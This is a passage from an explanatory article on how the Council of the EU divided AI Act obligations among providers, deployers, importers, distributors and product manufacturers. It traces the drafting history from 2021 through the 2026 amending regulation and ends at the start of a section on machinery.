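# The Council of the EU and the division of AI Act duties among providers, deployers and other companies

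## Roles in EU product law and how the Council formed its position

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a single text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

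An AI system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone: one writes the software, another brings it into the EU, a third sells it, and a bank or a hospital runs it. The Act attaches duties to each of these roles, so a company's legal obligations depend heavily on which one it has. Most of the roles come from older EU laws on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices, and much of what national officials changed in the Council makes sense only in light of those laws.

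### The product-law template

Since 2008 the EU has written many of its product laws to a common pattern, the New Legislative Framework. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the framework's central text, provides model articles for legislators to copy into laws on particular products. The European Commission's page about the framework describes the Decision as "a template for future product harmonisation legislation". The Decision puts no duties on companies directly. Legislators may depart from the model where a sector calls for it, but they should justify the departure.

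In the model articles, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The manufacturer designs the product to meet the legal requirements and draws up the technical documentation. It then carries out the conformity assessment, or has it carried out, to check that the product meets those requirements. By affixing the CE marking, it takes full responsibility for the product's conformity. The European Parliament and Council reasoned in 2008 that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, and that conformity assessment should therefore "remain the obligation of the manufacturer alone".

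Importers and distributors check that the manufacturer has met its obligations. An importer is the EU-based company that brings in a product from outside the EU. Before selling the product, it must make sure that the manufacturer has completed the assessment and that the marking and documents are in order. It must also put its own name and address on the product. A distributor, such as a wholesaler or a shop, has lighter duties. It must act with due care and check for the marking, the documents and instructions that local customers can read. Neither repeats the assessment, and either one takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it sells the product under its own name or alters it in a way that may affect compliance. The AI Act later adapted this rule.

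The Decision's term "economic operators" covers the manufacturer, its authorised representative (an EU-based agent with a written mandate), the importer and the distributor, but not the person who uses the product. End-users appear mainly as readers of the safety instructions. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules which Noerr's *EU’s new Blue Guide* describes as legally non-binding, takes the same approach. Under it, even a consumer who acts as the importer of a product cannot have compliance duties, according to White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*. Rules on how an employer must run a machine are part of workplace-safety law.

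The template may change, because the Commission announced in its 2026 work programme that it would review the framework as part of a planned "European product act". In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the act as still forthcoming.

### From manufacturer to provider

The Commission built its 2021 proposal on this pattern. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the whole Act as one module of the framework and holds that terms such as "importer", "CE marking", "provider" and "substantial modification" draw their legal meaning from the 2008 Decision. That is right for "importer" and "CE marking" but too strong for "provider", which the Decision does not define. The Commission wrote that definition by adapting the definition of a manufacturer to software, and it also added one role that has no counterpart in the Decision.

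| Role in the AI Act | Who holds it | Counterpart in the 2008 Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark | Manufacturer |
| Authorised representative | An EU-based person with a provider's written mandate to act for it | Authorised representative |
| Importer | An EU-based company that first places on the EU market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU | Importer |
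| Distributor | A company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available on the EU market | Distributor |
| Product manufacturer | The maker of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that falls under EU product-safety law | Manufacturer, but of the whole product |
| User ("deployer" in the final Act) | The person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | None |

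The words "puts it into service" extend the role of provider beyond sellers. A hospital that develops a diagnostic system for its own wards under its own name is a provider, even if it never markets the system.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal lists requirements for data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider had to build the system to meet these requirements and take it through a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Importers and distributors had to check that the provider had done so, much as they do with toys. Users had fewer duties, mainly following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system's performance.

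Product law mostly leaves users alone, but the case for regulating them is stronger with AI systems because users help determine the outcome. A lift is largely finished when it leaves the factory, whereas the results of a credit-scoring system depend partly on the data a bank feeds into it, and their effect on an applicant depends on what the bank's staff do with the score. The provider may see neither the data nor what the staff do. The kind of harm also differs. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) places the Act within the New Legislative Framework but finds its recurrent reference to fundamental rights unusual there. Discrimination in lending, for example, can start in the software but reach the applicant only through a decision at the bank, where the product-law template imposes no duties.

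A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of products, or are themselves products, regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I (Annex II in the drafts), if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party. Article 6(2) covers systems with one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or sorting job applications.

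Both routes have since narrowed, and both now rely on the provider's own judgement. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that put the Council's text before ministers, proposed to exempt Annex III systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. The final Act has a related exception for systems that pose no significant risk, and a provider that relies on it must document its own assessment. On the product side, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, ties "safety function" to the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. Software in a lift has such a function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only makes the lift more convenient or efficient,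 even though the lift falls under EU safety law.

### How the Council works

A draft law passes through three levels of the Council. First, a working party of national officials goes through the text article by article. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or telecom working party. The text then goes to Coreper, a committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and finally to the ministers. The member state that holds the six-month presidency chairs these meetings and, more importantly, redrafts the text. Its drafts, called presidency compromise texts, aim at a version that enough governments can accept. This kind of law needs only a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council takes the resulting position, called the general approach, into negotiations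 with Parliament.

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) illustrates the Council's routine. In it, the incoming Czech presidency set out numbered options on four disputed subjects: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. The presidency asked delegations to state their preferences on 5 July, planned a new draft before the end of that month, and wanted written comments by 2 September. The division of duties among companies was not one of the four subjects, which suggests that officials worked it out mainly through drafting and written comments.

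### From the first objections to the Act

The telecom working party took up the proposal in April 2021, under Portugal's presidency. Slovenia took over in July and in October asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, which included the duties of every role. Eighteen member states replied. In comments circulated by the Council of the European Union (2021), Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier would be responsible for lowering a risk or for acting after damage. It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, and warned that all responsibility could then end up with the user.

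The Slovenian presidency issued a progress report on 22 November 2021. Its formal title is *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), since Council papers on the file often carry the title of the draft law. Two of its points set the agenda for the later work on roles.

Point 26 concerned the boundaries between actors. Several member states had noted that providers would carry most of the obligations, yet in complex AI value chains it is not always clear where one company's role ends and another's begins. The presidency concluded that it might be necessary to reconsider the division of responsibilities so that the law better matched how companies design, market and operate AI. The objection concerns a basic assumption of the template, that one company knows the whole product.

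Point 28 of the report deals with other EU laws and refers to "many delegations" rather than several. Existing AI systems had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the New Legislative Framework and sectoral rules, among others, and governments feared that actors in the value chain could face conflicting obligations. A bank, for instance, already answers to data-protection authorities and financial supervisors for how it handles loan applications, and a medical-device maker already runs a risk-management process under its sector's law.

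The first redraft was Slovenia's partial compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which covered only Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III. It refined the definitions of provider and user and added one of "manufacturer". There was not enough time to redraft Articles 8 to 22, which contained the requirements for high-risk systems and most of the provider's duties, so the definitions changed before most of the duties attached to them had been redrafted.

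France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, redrafted the remaining articles and presented a complete text on 17 June. The Czech presidency then produced three more drafts and a final version between July and November. On 18 November 2022 the ambassadors backed that version unanimously, though the rules did not require unanimity, and on 6 December the ministers adopted it without changes as the general approach. In presenting it, the Council returned to both of the 2021 complaints. It cited "complex value chains" as the reason for clarifying roles, pointed to a new Article 23a on when other companies take on a provider's responsibilities, and set out to clarify how the Act fits with data-protection and sectoral law. A new title dealt with general-purpose AI.

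Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission began trilogues that month, closed talks to settle a common text, and reached a provisional agreement in December. Compliance along the supply chain was by then a practical problem for engineers. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) tested their compliance method on an automotive supply chain in which several parties must work together to meet the requirements. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and was published in the Official Journal on 12 July.

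### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. As the first date approached, the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise providers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026. The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, which the ambassadors confirmed a week later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, less than four weeks before the duties for Annex III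 uses were due to start.

Under Article 113 of the Act as amended, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. This delays the rules by sixteen months for a credit-scoring system and by twelve months for a medical device. The delay covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers.

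The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. The European Parliament and Council apply this test to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully marketed one unit in time can keep selling identical units without new obligations. A private bank could thus keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2027 with no fixed end date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

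## Duties of users, importers and distributors, and the change of name to deployer

Article 29 of the Commission's 2021 proposal required users of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and check any input data they controlled. The Council kept these duties and added others. Most of the additions first appeared in the French presidency's redraft of Articles 16 to 29, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The presidency circulated it on 3 February 2022 for discussion in the telecom working party a week later.

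### What users must do

The main addition concerned human oversight. The Commission had left users free to organise their own staff for the oversight measures that the provider indicated, but had not explicitly required users to carry out those measures. The French text did. A new paragraph 1a also required users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, since a loan officer who is not allowed to depart from a credit score can do little to oversee it.

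Users are responsible for input data only to the extent that they control them. For example, a bank that enters applicants' incomes and debts must ensure that these data are relevant to the system's intended purpose. If the system instead draws on a credit bureau's files, the bank may control very little of the input, and its duty covers only that part.

In its general approach of December 2022, the Council of the European Union required users to monitor the system according to its instructions. If a user found that the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff followed the instructions, it had to inform the provider or distributor and suspend use. It also had to report any serious incident and stop using the system. If it could not reach the provider, it took over the provider's duty to report the incident to the authorities. The Commission's version of the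 user's reporting duty had also covered malfunctions, but the Council dropped them.

The Commission had proposed that users keep logs, the automatic records of what a system does, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The French presidency replaced this with a minimum of six months, to match a change it had made for providers and justified by current practice in the sector. The minimum covers only logs under the user's control, and other laws can set a different period. The general approach mentions data-protection law in particular, which often favours earlier deletion.

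France also added a duty for users to cooperate with national authorities, which importers and distributors already had. Users still had to use the provider's information about the system in any data protection impact assessment, the risk study that EU data-protection law requires before certain uses of personal data. That duty came from the Commission.

The duty to register was added later and applied only to the public sector. Under the general approach, a public authority had to register itself in an EU database and select the system it planned to use before using any system listed in Annex III. If the provider had not registered the system, the authority could not use it and had to tell the provider or distributor. Parliament also wanted the largest digital platforms, which EU competition rules call gatekeepers, to register their use. The draft agreement that the Council of the European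 Union circulated on 25 September 2023 required only public bodies and those acting for them to register, and allowed other deployers to do so voluntarily.

### Banks and law enforcement

Banks already keep records and run internal controls under financial law. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank that complied with the governance rules in the EU's banking directive would meet its monitoring duty as a user, and it could keep an AI system's logs with its other records. The Council extended this treatment from credit institutions to all financial institutions subject to comparable governance rules, including insurers. At the same time, it added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses.

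The concession leaves in place the duties to follow instructions, assign competent staff and check input data. On a literal reading it covers only monitoring, so a bank would still have to report serious incidents and suspend a dangerous system. The Council was more explicit about banks that are themselves providers. Financial rules could replace much of the quality management system that the Act requires, but not its parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

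Law enforcement received other exemptions because governments wanted to protect confidential operations. Police need not disclose sensitive operational data when they report a problem with a system. The general approach also exempted law enforcement, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registration. In a note of 24 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's Spanish presidency proposed to keep almost all of the law-enforcement exceptions but to compromise on registration. Police would register their systems, with limited information, in a secure database that authorities could see but the public could not.

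### What importers and distributors verify

Articles 26 and 27 of the drafts, which became Articles 23 and 24 of the Act, closely follow the template used in product law. The Council's changes mostly specified which documents each company had to check for.

Before placing a high-risk system on the EU market, an importer must verify that:

- the provider has carried out the conformity assessment;
- the provider has drawn up the technical documentation;
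- the system bears the CE marking and comes with the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that it complies, and instructions for use;
- the provider has appointed an authorised representative in the EU.

The last check was new in the French redraft. The Commission had required a representative only where no importer could be identified, but the Council required every provider outside the EU to appoint one. France also required importers to keep copies of the declaration, the instructions and any certificate from an outside body for ten years. In return, the Council removed the importer's duty to give authorities access to the system's logs, which an importer would rarely hold.

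A distributor checks for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions. The Commission had also wanted it to verify that the provider and importer had met all their obligations under the regulation, which would have been close to a full audit. The Council reduced this to checking the importer's name and address on the product and the provider's quality management system. The name and address are easy to check, but a quality management system consists of a company's internal procedures, which a distributor can hardly judge from outside, so it will probably rely on the provider's word.

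Importers and distributors must both hold back a system that they have reason to think does not comply. The Council raised the threshold for importers to "sufficient reasons", but for distributors any reason to consider the system non-compliant is still enough. The Council's text also expressly requires distributors to correct, withdraw or recall the system after a sale, or to make sure that another company does so. Its article on importers contains no such duty, which is odd because distributors have lighter checks to make before the sale.

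### A credit-scoring system from outside the EU

Suppose a private bank in the EU wants software to score loan applicants. A company outside the EU makes the software and sells it under its own name. An importer brings it into the EU, and a distributor sells it to the bank. The Council's 2022 text divides the duties among these companies as follows.

| Who | Before the bank uses the system | Afterwards |
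|---|---|---|
| Provider | Builds the system to the requirements, documents and assesses it, affixes the CE marking, registers it and appoints a representative | Keeps the documents for ten years, investigates faults and corrects them |
| Authorised representative | Verifies that the declaration, documentation and assessment exist | Holds copies for the authorities and ends its mandate if the provider breaks the rules |
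| Importer | Checks the assessment, documents, marking and representative, and adds its own name and address | Keeps copies for ten years and answers the authorities' requests |
| Distributor | Checks the marking, declaration, instructions, importer's details and provider's quality management | Corrects, withdraws or recalls a non-compliant system, or makes sure that others do |
| Bank (user) | Assigns competent staff to oversight and prepares any data protection impact assessment | Follows the instructions, supplies relevant data, monitors, reports problems, suspends use if necessary and keeps the logs |

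Only the provider tests the software, and for credit scoring it carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The representative, the importer and the distributor then check that the paperwork exists. If the provider has overlooked a bias against some group of applicants, the bank is the first organisation in the chain with a realistic chance of noticing it.

If the bank's staff notice after some months that the system is rejecting almost everyone from one district, although their incomes resemble those of successful applicants elsewhere, the bank informs the provider or distributor and stops using the system. The provider must investigate, and another of France's additions requires it to do so with the user who reported the problem. Working together is sensible because the cause may lie in the bank's data. If the software is at fault, the provider corrects or withdraws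 it and tells the distributor, the importer and its representative. If the bank repaired the software itself, it could become a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

The bank's size does not affect its duties, though it might have under the Council's text, which exempted micro and small enterprises in the entries on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. In September 2023 the presidency asked governments to give up both exemptions, arguing that a harmful system's effect on people's rights does not depend on the size of the company.

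### From "user" to "deployer"

The Council did not use the word "deployer", so nobody in the example is called one. Members of Parliament introduced it in their amendments, some of which also proposed terms such as "end recipient" and "affected person" for people affected by a system. Yesiltuna (2026) found "deployer" nowhere in the Commission's proposal and only once in earlier EU law, in a non-binding recital to a directive on payment services.

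The Council kept "user" in its general approach. The Council presidency still wrote "users" in a note of 10 July 2023, apart from a single "users/deployers", and in the attached draft agreement providers still investigated faults with "the reporting user". The joint text used "deployers" by 25 September at the latest. Article 2 of the draft agreement of that date applies the Act to "deployers" in the EU, and the negotiators had already provisionally agreed a provision in Article 51 on voluntary registration by "deployers". The presidency did not list the word among the points on which it asked governments for flexibility, which suggests that few of them objected to the change.

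Parliament's records give two reasons for the change. "Deployer" is the usual term among people who work on AI, and "user" would overlap with other laws, "such as the GDPR", the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The second reason is weak as stated. Yesiltuna points out that the GDPR does not define "user" and mentions it three times, only in the recitals. He finds a better case in product law, where the rules on medical devices refer to a "user", those on machinery to a "professional user" and those on market surveillance to an "end user". This overlap creates a real risk of confusion in a hospital, for example, where "user" could plausibly mean the doctor at the screen or the institution that bought the system, and the AI Act's duties fall on the institution.

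Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User accounts*, object to both "user" and "deployer". They argue that technical terms lose their established meaning when legislators move them into law, which makes later interpretation hard to predict. They are also concerned about public administration, because public law traditionally deals with an authority and a citizen, while the AI Act adds a "user-deployer" that may be a ministry or a private firm. The Act's vocabulary largely leaves citizens out, and going back to "user" would not change that.

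The word was also hard to translate. The Italian version of the Act borrows "deployer", and the French has *déployeur*. German uses *Betreiber*, an established term for the operator of a technical installation, and therefore needs another word, *Akteur*, for the Act's wider category of "operator". Spanish has *responsable del despliegue*, the person responsible for deployment. The Dutch *gebruiksverantwoordelijke* copies the form of the Dutch word for a data controller under the GDPR. The Croatian term describes a subject that introduces the system, which could suggest whoever installs the software. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, so a court cannot treat the English as the original, but the definition attached to each term should prevent most misunderstandings.

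The Council differed from Parliament on the definition, which matters more than the name. The Commission's definition of "user" made an exception for personal, non-professional activity. Parliament changed only the name, to "deployer", while the Council kept "user" but removed the exception from the definition. France's redraft put the exception in a new paragraph 7 of Article 29, so that private individuals were users but had none of that article's duties. By the general approach, the exception had moved to Article 2, on the scope of the Act, and no longer covered the transparency obligations.

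There is a small practical difference. Under the Council's text, someone who tried out an emotion recognition system on dinner guests would have been a user and would have had to tell them. Article 3(4) of the final Act restores the exception for personal, non-professional activity to the definition, so this person is not a deployer and has no deployer's duty to inform the guests. Replacing "user" with "deployer" did not by itself change anything for banks or ministries.

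### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Parliament's more consequential proposal was a new Article 29a, which required deployers to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights before they put it into use. The Council's general approach contained no such duty.

In July 2023 the presidency suggested accepting a reduced form of Parliament's proposed assessment. Only public-sector users would carry it out, and only for matters that other duties, such as a data protection impact assessment, did not already cover. They would check that the provider had met its obligations on risk management, data and information for users, then concentrate on the remaining risks. Parliament had also wanted a six-week consultation with authorities and representatives of the people affected, which the presidency proposed to drop or make voluntary.

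By 24 November the presidency considered some form of assessment "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement, and it linked this to the harder talks on prohibited practices and police use. It now offered a "light version", which also covered private companies that provide services of general interest. Notifying the market surveillance authority of the results, on a standard template, could replace the consultation. The provisional deal of December 2023 included an assessment "for certain AI systems", according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*.

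Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. Parliament obtained this duty, but the Council kept it from applying to most of the private sector. It covers public bodies and private companies providing public services when they use systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The private bank in the example therefore has to make an assessment. Under both of the presidency's offers, it would have had to do so only if its lending counted as a service of general interest. Most private employers that use AI to sort job applications do not have to make an assessment, even though that use is also high-risk.

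The 2026 amending regulation makes the assessment easier to prepare by letting the deployer refer to a data protection impact assessment, or copy the relevant part, where it already covers a point. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for overseeing the Act, must provide a questionnaire template that allows this. The European Parliament and Council did not change who must carry out the assessment.

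### Changes for deployers in 2026

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most deployer duties for high-risk systems start later, but the AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, including a bank that uses AI only to draft letters.

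Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission and the member states must help, for instance with practical examples of how to comply. The change clearly weakens the duty. An authority can still ask a bank what training it offered, but it will find it harder to fault the bank if an employee learned little.

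Another change, in the new Article 4a, allows deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. A bank, for example, may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, to find out whether a credit-scoring system disadvantages an ethnic group. Deployers may use such data only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not pass them to anyone else. The bank can therefore test the system on its own applicants, but it cannot send the sensitive records to the provider who would have to repair the software.

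The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The legislators divided responsibility by what each party controls. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system made to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material, so a company that makes ordinary advertising pictures with a poorly protected image generator is not responsible for the missing safeguards.

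The Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26, the final Act's list of deployer duties, with particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities. The guidelines could settle practical questions that the article leaves open, such as how much authority a loan officer needs to oversee a credit score.

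## When another company becomes the provider, and the fit with product law

A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has only a user's duties as long as it leaves the system largely unchanged. If it retrains the system on its own customers' data, or resells it under its own brand, it may become the provider and take on much heavier duties. Article 28 of the Commission's 2021 proposal set out when this happens. In February 2022 the French presidency replaced it with a new Article 23a. Some of the changes were substantial, although the presidency's note, circulated by the Council of the EU, described the new text as slightly modified.

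### What turns a company into the provider

| What the other company does | Commission's Article 28 (2021) | Council's Article 23a (2022) | Article 25 of the Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | Becomes a provider; the first provider stays one | Becomes the provider, subject to contract; the first provider drops out | Same as the Council's text |
| Changes the purpose of a high-risk system | Becomes the provider; the first provider drops out | No separate rule | No separate rule |
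| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Becomes the provider; the first provider drops out | Same | Same, if the system remains high-risk |
| Changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk | Not covered | Becomes a provider; the first provider stays one | Becomes the provider; the first provider drops out |

The Council's most important addition, in Article 23a, makes a company the provider of an ordinary system if it puts that system to a high-risk use the maker never intended. Suppose an employer buys a program that sorts documents by topic and uses it to rank job applications, which is a high-risk use. The program's maker never intended this use and so has no high-risk duties. Under the Commission's text, the employer had none of a provider's duties either, unless it put the program into service under its own name. Otherwise, nobody would have had to assess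 the program for ranking applicants. Under Article 23a, the employer becomes the provider. The Council also added a condition under which a company becomes the provider in cases involving general-purpose AI.

France's draft still contained the rule on changing the purpose of a system that is already high-risk, but the Council's general approach deleted it. The deletion probably made little difference, because the definition of "substantial modification" already covers a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

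The final Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment. A bank that retrains a credit-scoring system within limits the provider set in advance can therefore remain a deployer. If the bank adds a type of data that the provider never considered, and this affects the system's compliance, the bank becomes the provider and the system needs a new assessment.

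### Contracts and the release of the first provider

Under the product-law template, a company that sells a product under its own name becomes its manufacturer, regardless of its contracts. The Council's general approach made this rule more flexible by applying it "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are allocated otherwise". A reseller with no engineers can therefore put its logo on a credit-scoring system and leave the documentation and testing to the company that built it.

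In 2021 Belgium had worried that contracts might push all responsibility onto the user. The Council's clause hardly allows that, because it applies only after rebranding, when the duties would otherwise fall on the company that added its name. But the clause leaves open which company an authority should pursue if the duties are not met. The contract might determine who is legally the provider, or only who does the work and pays for mistakes.

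The next paragraph of Article 23a makes this question harder to answer because it releases the first provider whenever another company rebrands the system, with no exception for contracts. On a literal reading, the first provider could have all the duties by contract and none under the regulation. A court would more likely find that such a contract prevents the change of provider. The Act kept the clause, and the guidelines that the Commission must issue on Article 25 could settle the question.

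Releasing the original provider from its duties is reasonable after a substantial modification, because it can't answer for software that someone else has rewritten. It is harder to justify after rebranding, when the software is the same and the original provider still knows it best. The Commission had kept that company as a provider after rebranding, but the Council preferred to have a single responsible company.

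The Council did not release the first provider when another company gave an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This had little practical effect because the maker of an ordinary system has no high-risk duties. The final Act releases the first provider in all these cases, but only for "that specific AI system", so a company whose customer has modified one copy remains the provider of all the others.

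### What Parliament added

The general approach did not require the first provider to help the new one, nor did it regulate contracts with component suppliers. Both rules came from Parliament's position of June 2023, which required the first provider to hand over the technical documentation and give the new provider the information, technical access and help it needed. It also required a high-risk provider and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to agree in writing on what the suppliers would provide.

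The negotiators settled Article 23a and the article on product manufacturers late. They had provisionally agreed the rest of Articles 16 to 27 in the second and third trilogues, according to a note that the Council of the European Union circulated on 24 November 2023. Neither outstanding article was on the list of twelve political topics for the final round, so officials seem to have resolved most of the differences in technical meetings.

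Article 25 of the Act keeps the Council's contract clause and its rule on product manufacturers, along with Parliament's cooperation duty and supplier agreements. The supplier rule exempts anyone who releases a tool or component to the public under an open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. The Act omits Parliament's proposal to make unfair terms unenforceable when a stronger company imposed them on a small one. A small provider that needs test results from a large supplier has a right to a written agreement but little power to negotiate its terms.

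### Whether the new provider gets the information it needs

Under the Council's text, a new provider could easily have lacked the information it needed to document its system. A company that substantially modifies a credit-scoring system, for example, has to document how the whole system was trained and tested, including the parts it did not build. It normally has only the instructions for use, because the first provider keeps the technical documentation for the authorities rather than for a successor. Unless the contract of sale covered this, the new provider would have had to reconstruct the documentation or negotiate for it.

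The cooperation duty largely solves this for systems that were high-risk from the start, because the first provider has already written the documentation. It helps much less with ordinary systems, whose makers may never have produced comparable documentation. These makers can also opt out of cooperating by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The maker of the document-sorting program can do this with one sentence in its terms of use, and the employer then gets no help. The opt-out is defensible, since the maker of a cheap office tool can't prepare for every use and the employer has been warned. In practice, however, the employer will often be unable to use the program lawfully to rank applicants.

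Parliament returned to the subject in 2026 by initiating an amendment to Article 25(2). The negotiating table that the Council of the European Union circulated on 17 April shows no change to that paragraph in either the Commission's proposal or the Council's mandate. As amended, the paragraph requires the first provider to supply, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. The negotiators also widened the opt-out, which in 2024 referred only to handing over documentation and now expressly covers cooperation as a whole.

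The amending regulation also makes it easier to punish a refusal. The 2024 Act did not list Article 25 among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council added the cooperation duty and the supplier agreements to that list. However, the new entry refers to "providers and operators", and the Act does not define a company that only supplies components as an operator. An authority could probably fine the provider of a high-risk system for having no written agreement, but may struggle to fine the supplier that refused to sign one.

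### Product manufacturers and the two lists of product laws

Many high-risk systems reach the market inside another product. The Commission's proposal covered these systems in a separate Article 24. A manufacturer that sold a product containing a high-risk AI system under its own name took responsibility for the system and had "the same obligations" as a provider. The French presidency deleted the article and moved the rule to Article 23a(3), which makes the manufacturer the provider.

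The new paragraph covers AI safety components that a manufacturer sells together with its product under its own name, and those that go into service under the manufacturer's name after the product is on the market, for example through a software upgrade. The Commission's article had not clearly covered upgrades. The Council's version became Article 25(3) of the Act almost unchanged.

The rule applies only to products under certain laws. Annex I of the Act has two lists:

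- Section A contains laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, alongside the sector's own law.
- Section B contains laws on sectors such as aviation, cars and railways, which mostly have their own approval systems. Almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products.

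For Section B, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's law. For aviation, the European Parliament and Council explain that this avoids interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. The drawback is timing, since the Council expected in a draft of 5 March 2026 that these laws would incorporate the requirements only "in due course".

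A Section A manufacturer must comply with both the AI Act and sector law, and governments had feared duplication since 2021. In Article 17(2a) of its general approach, the Council therefore allowed a provider that already needed a quality management system under sector law to include the AI Act's elements in it. A medical-device maker, for example, could add data management and AI testing to its existing procedures instead of creating a second set.

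The draft agreement that the Council of the European Union circulated in September 2023 included Parliament's proposal that the AI Act's requirements "shall be deemed to be fulfilled" where a Section A law already addressed them. The proposal also let providers build AI risk management into existing risk procedures. The final Act kept only the provision on risk procedures. Under Article 8(2), providers may combine tests, reports and documents, but they remain responsible for meeting every requirement of both laws.

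Sector law can also affect who becomes the provider. A recital of the Act preserves the medical-devices regulation's rule that certain changes, such as translating the instructions, do not count as modifications of the device. An importer that translates the manual for an AI diagnostic tool does not become its provider by doing so.

### A lift with a bought-in safety component

Suppose a lift maker buys an AI system, developed by a software company, that watches the doorway and stops the doors from closing on people. The lift maker sells the system as part of a lift under its own name. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component and lifts need an outside body's assessment.

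The lift maker is the provider, even though it may not have written any of the code. It has to show that the training data were suitable, for instance that they included wheelchairs and small children, and that the system works in poor light. Only the software company is likely to know this. The written agreement under Article 25(4) should therefore specify the test results and technical access that the lift maker will receive, and the lift maker should preferably settle these terms before it chooses the supplier.

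The lift maker can then put the AI documents in the same file as the lift's other documents and extend its quality system. The outside body that assesses the lift checks the AI requirements in the same procedure.

If the component keeps the software company's brand inside the lift, the software company is the provider of the AI system, and the lift maker is responsible for the lift under lift law. The case is harder if the software company has already marketed the component under its own name and the lift maker then sells it under another name. Article 25(3) makes the lift maker the provider but does not expressly release the software company. The rule on rebranding, which probably also applies, does release it. A careful contract would state which company carries out which duty.

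Years later, a maintenance firm might retrain the system so that the doors close faster. If the change affects the system's compliance and was not part of the original assessment, the firm becomes the provider.

### Machinery and safety components in 2026

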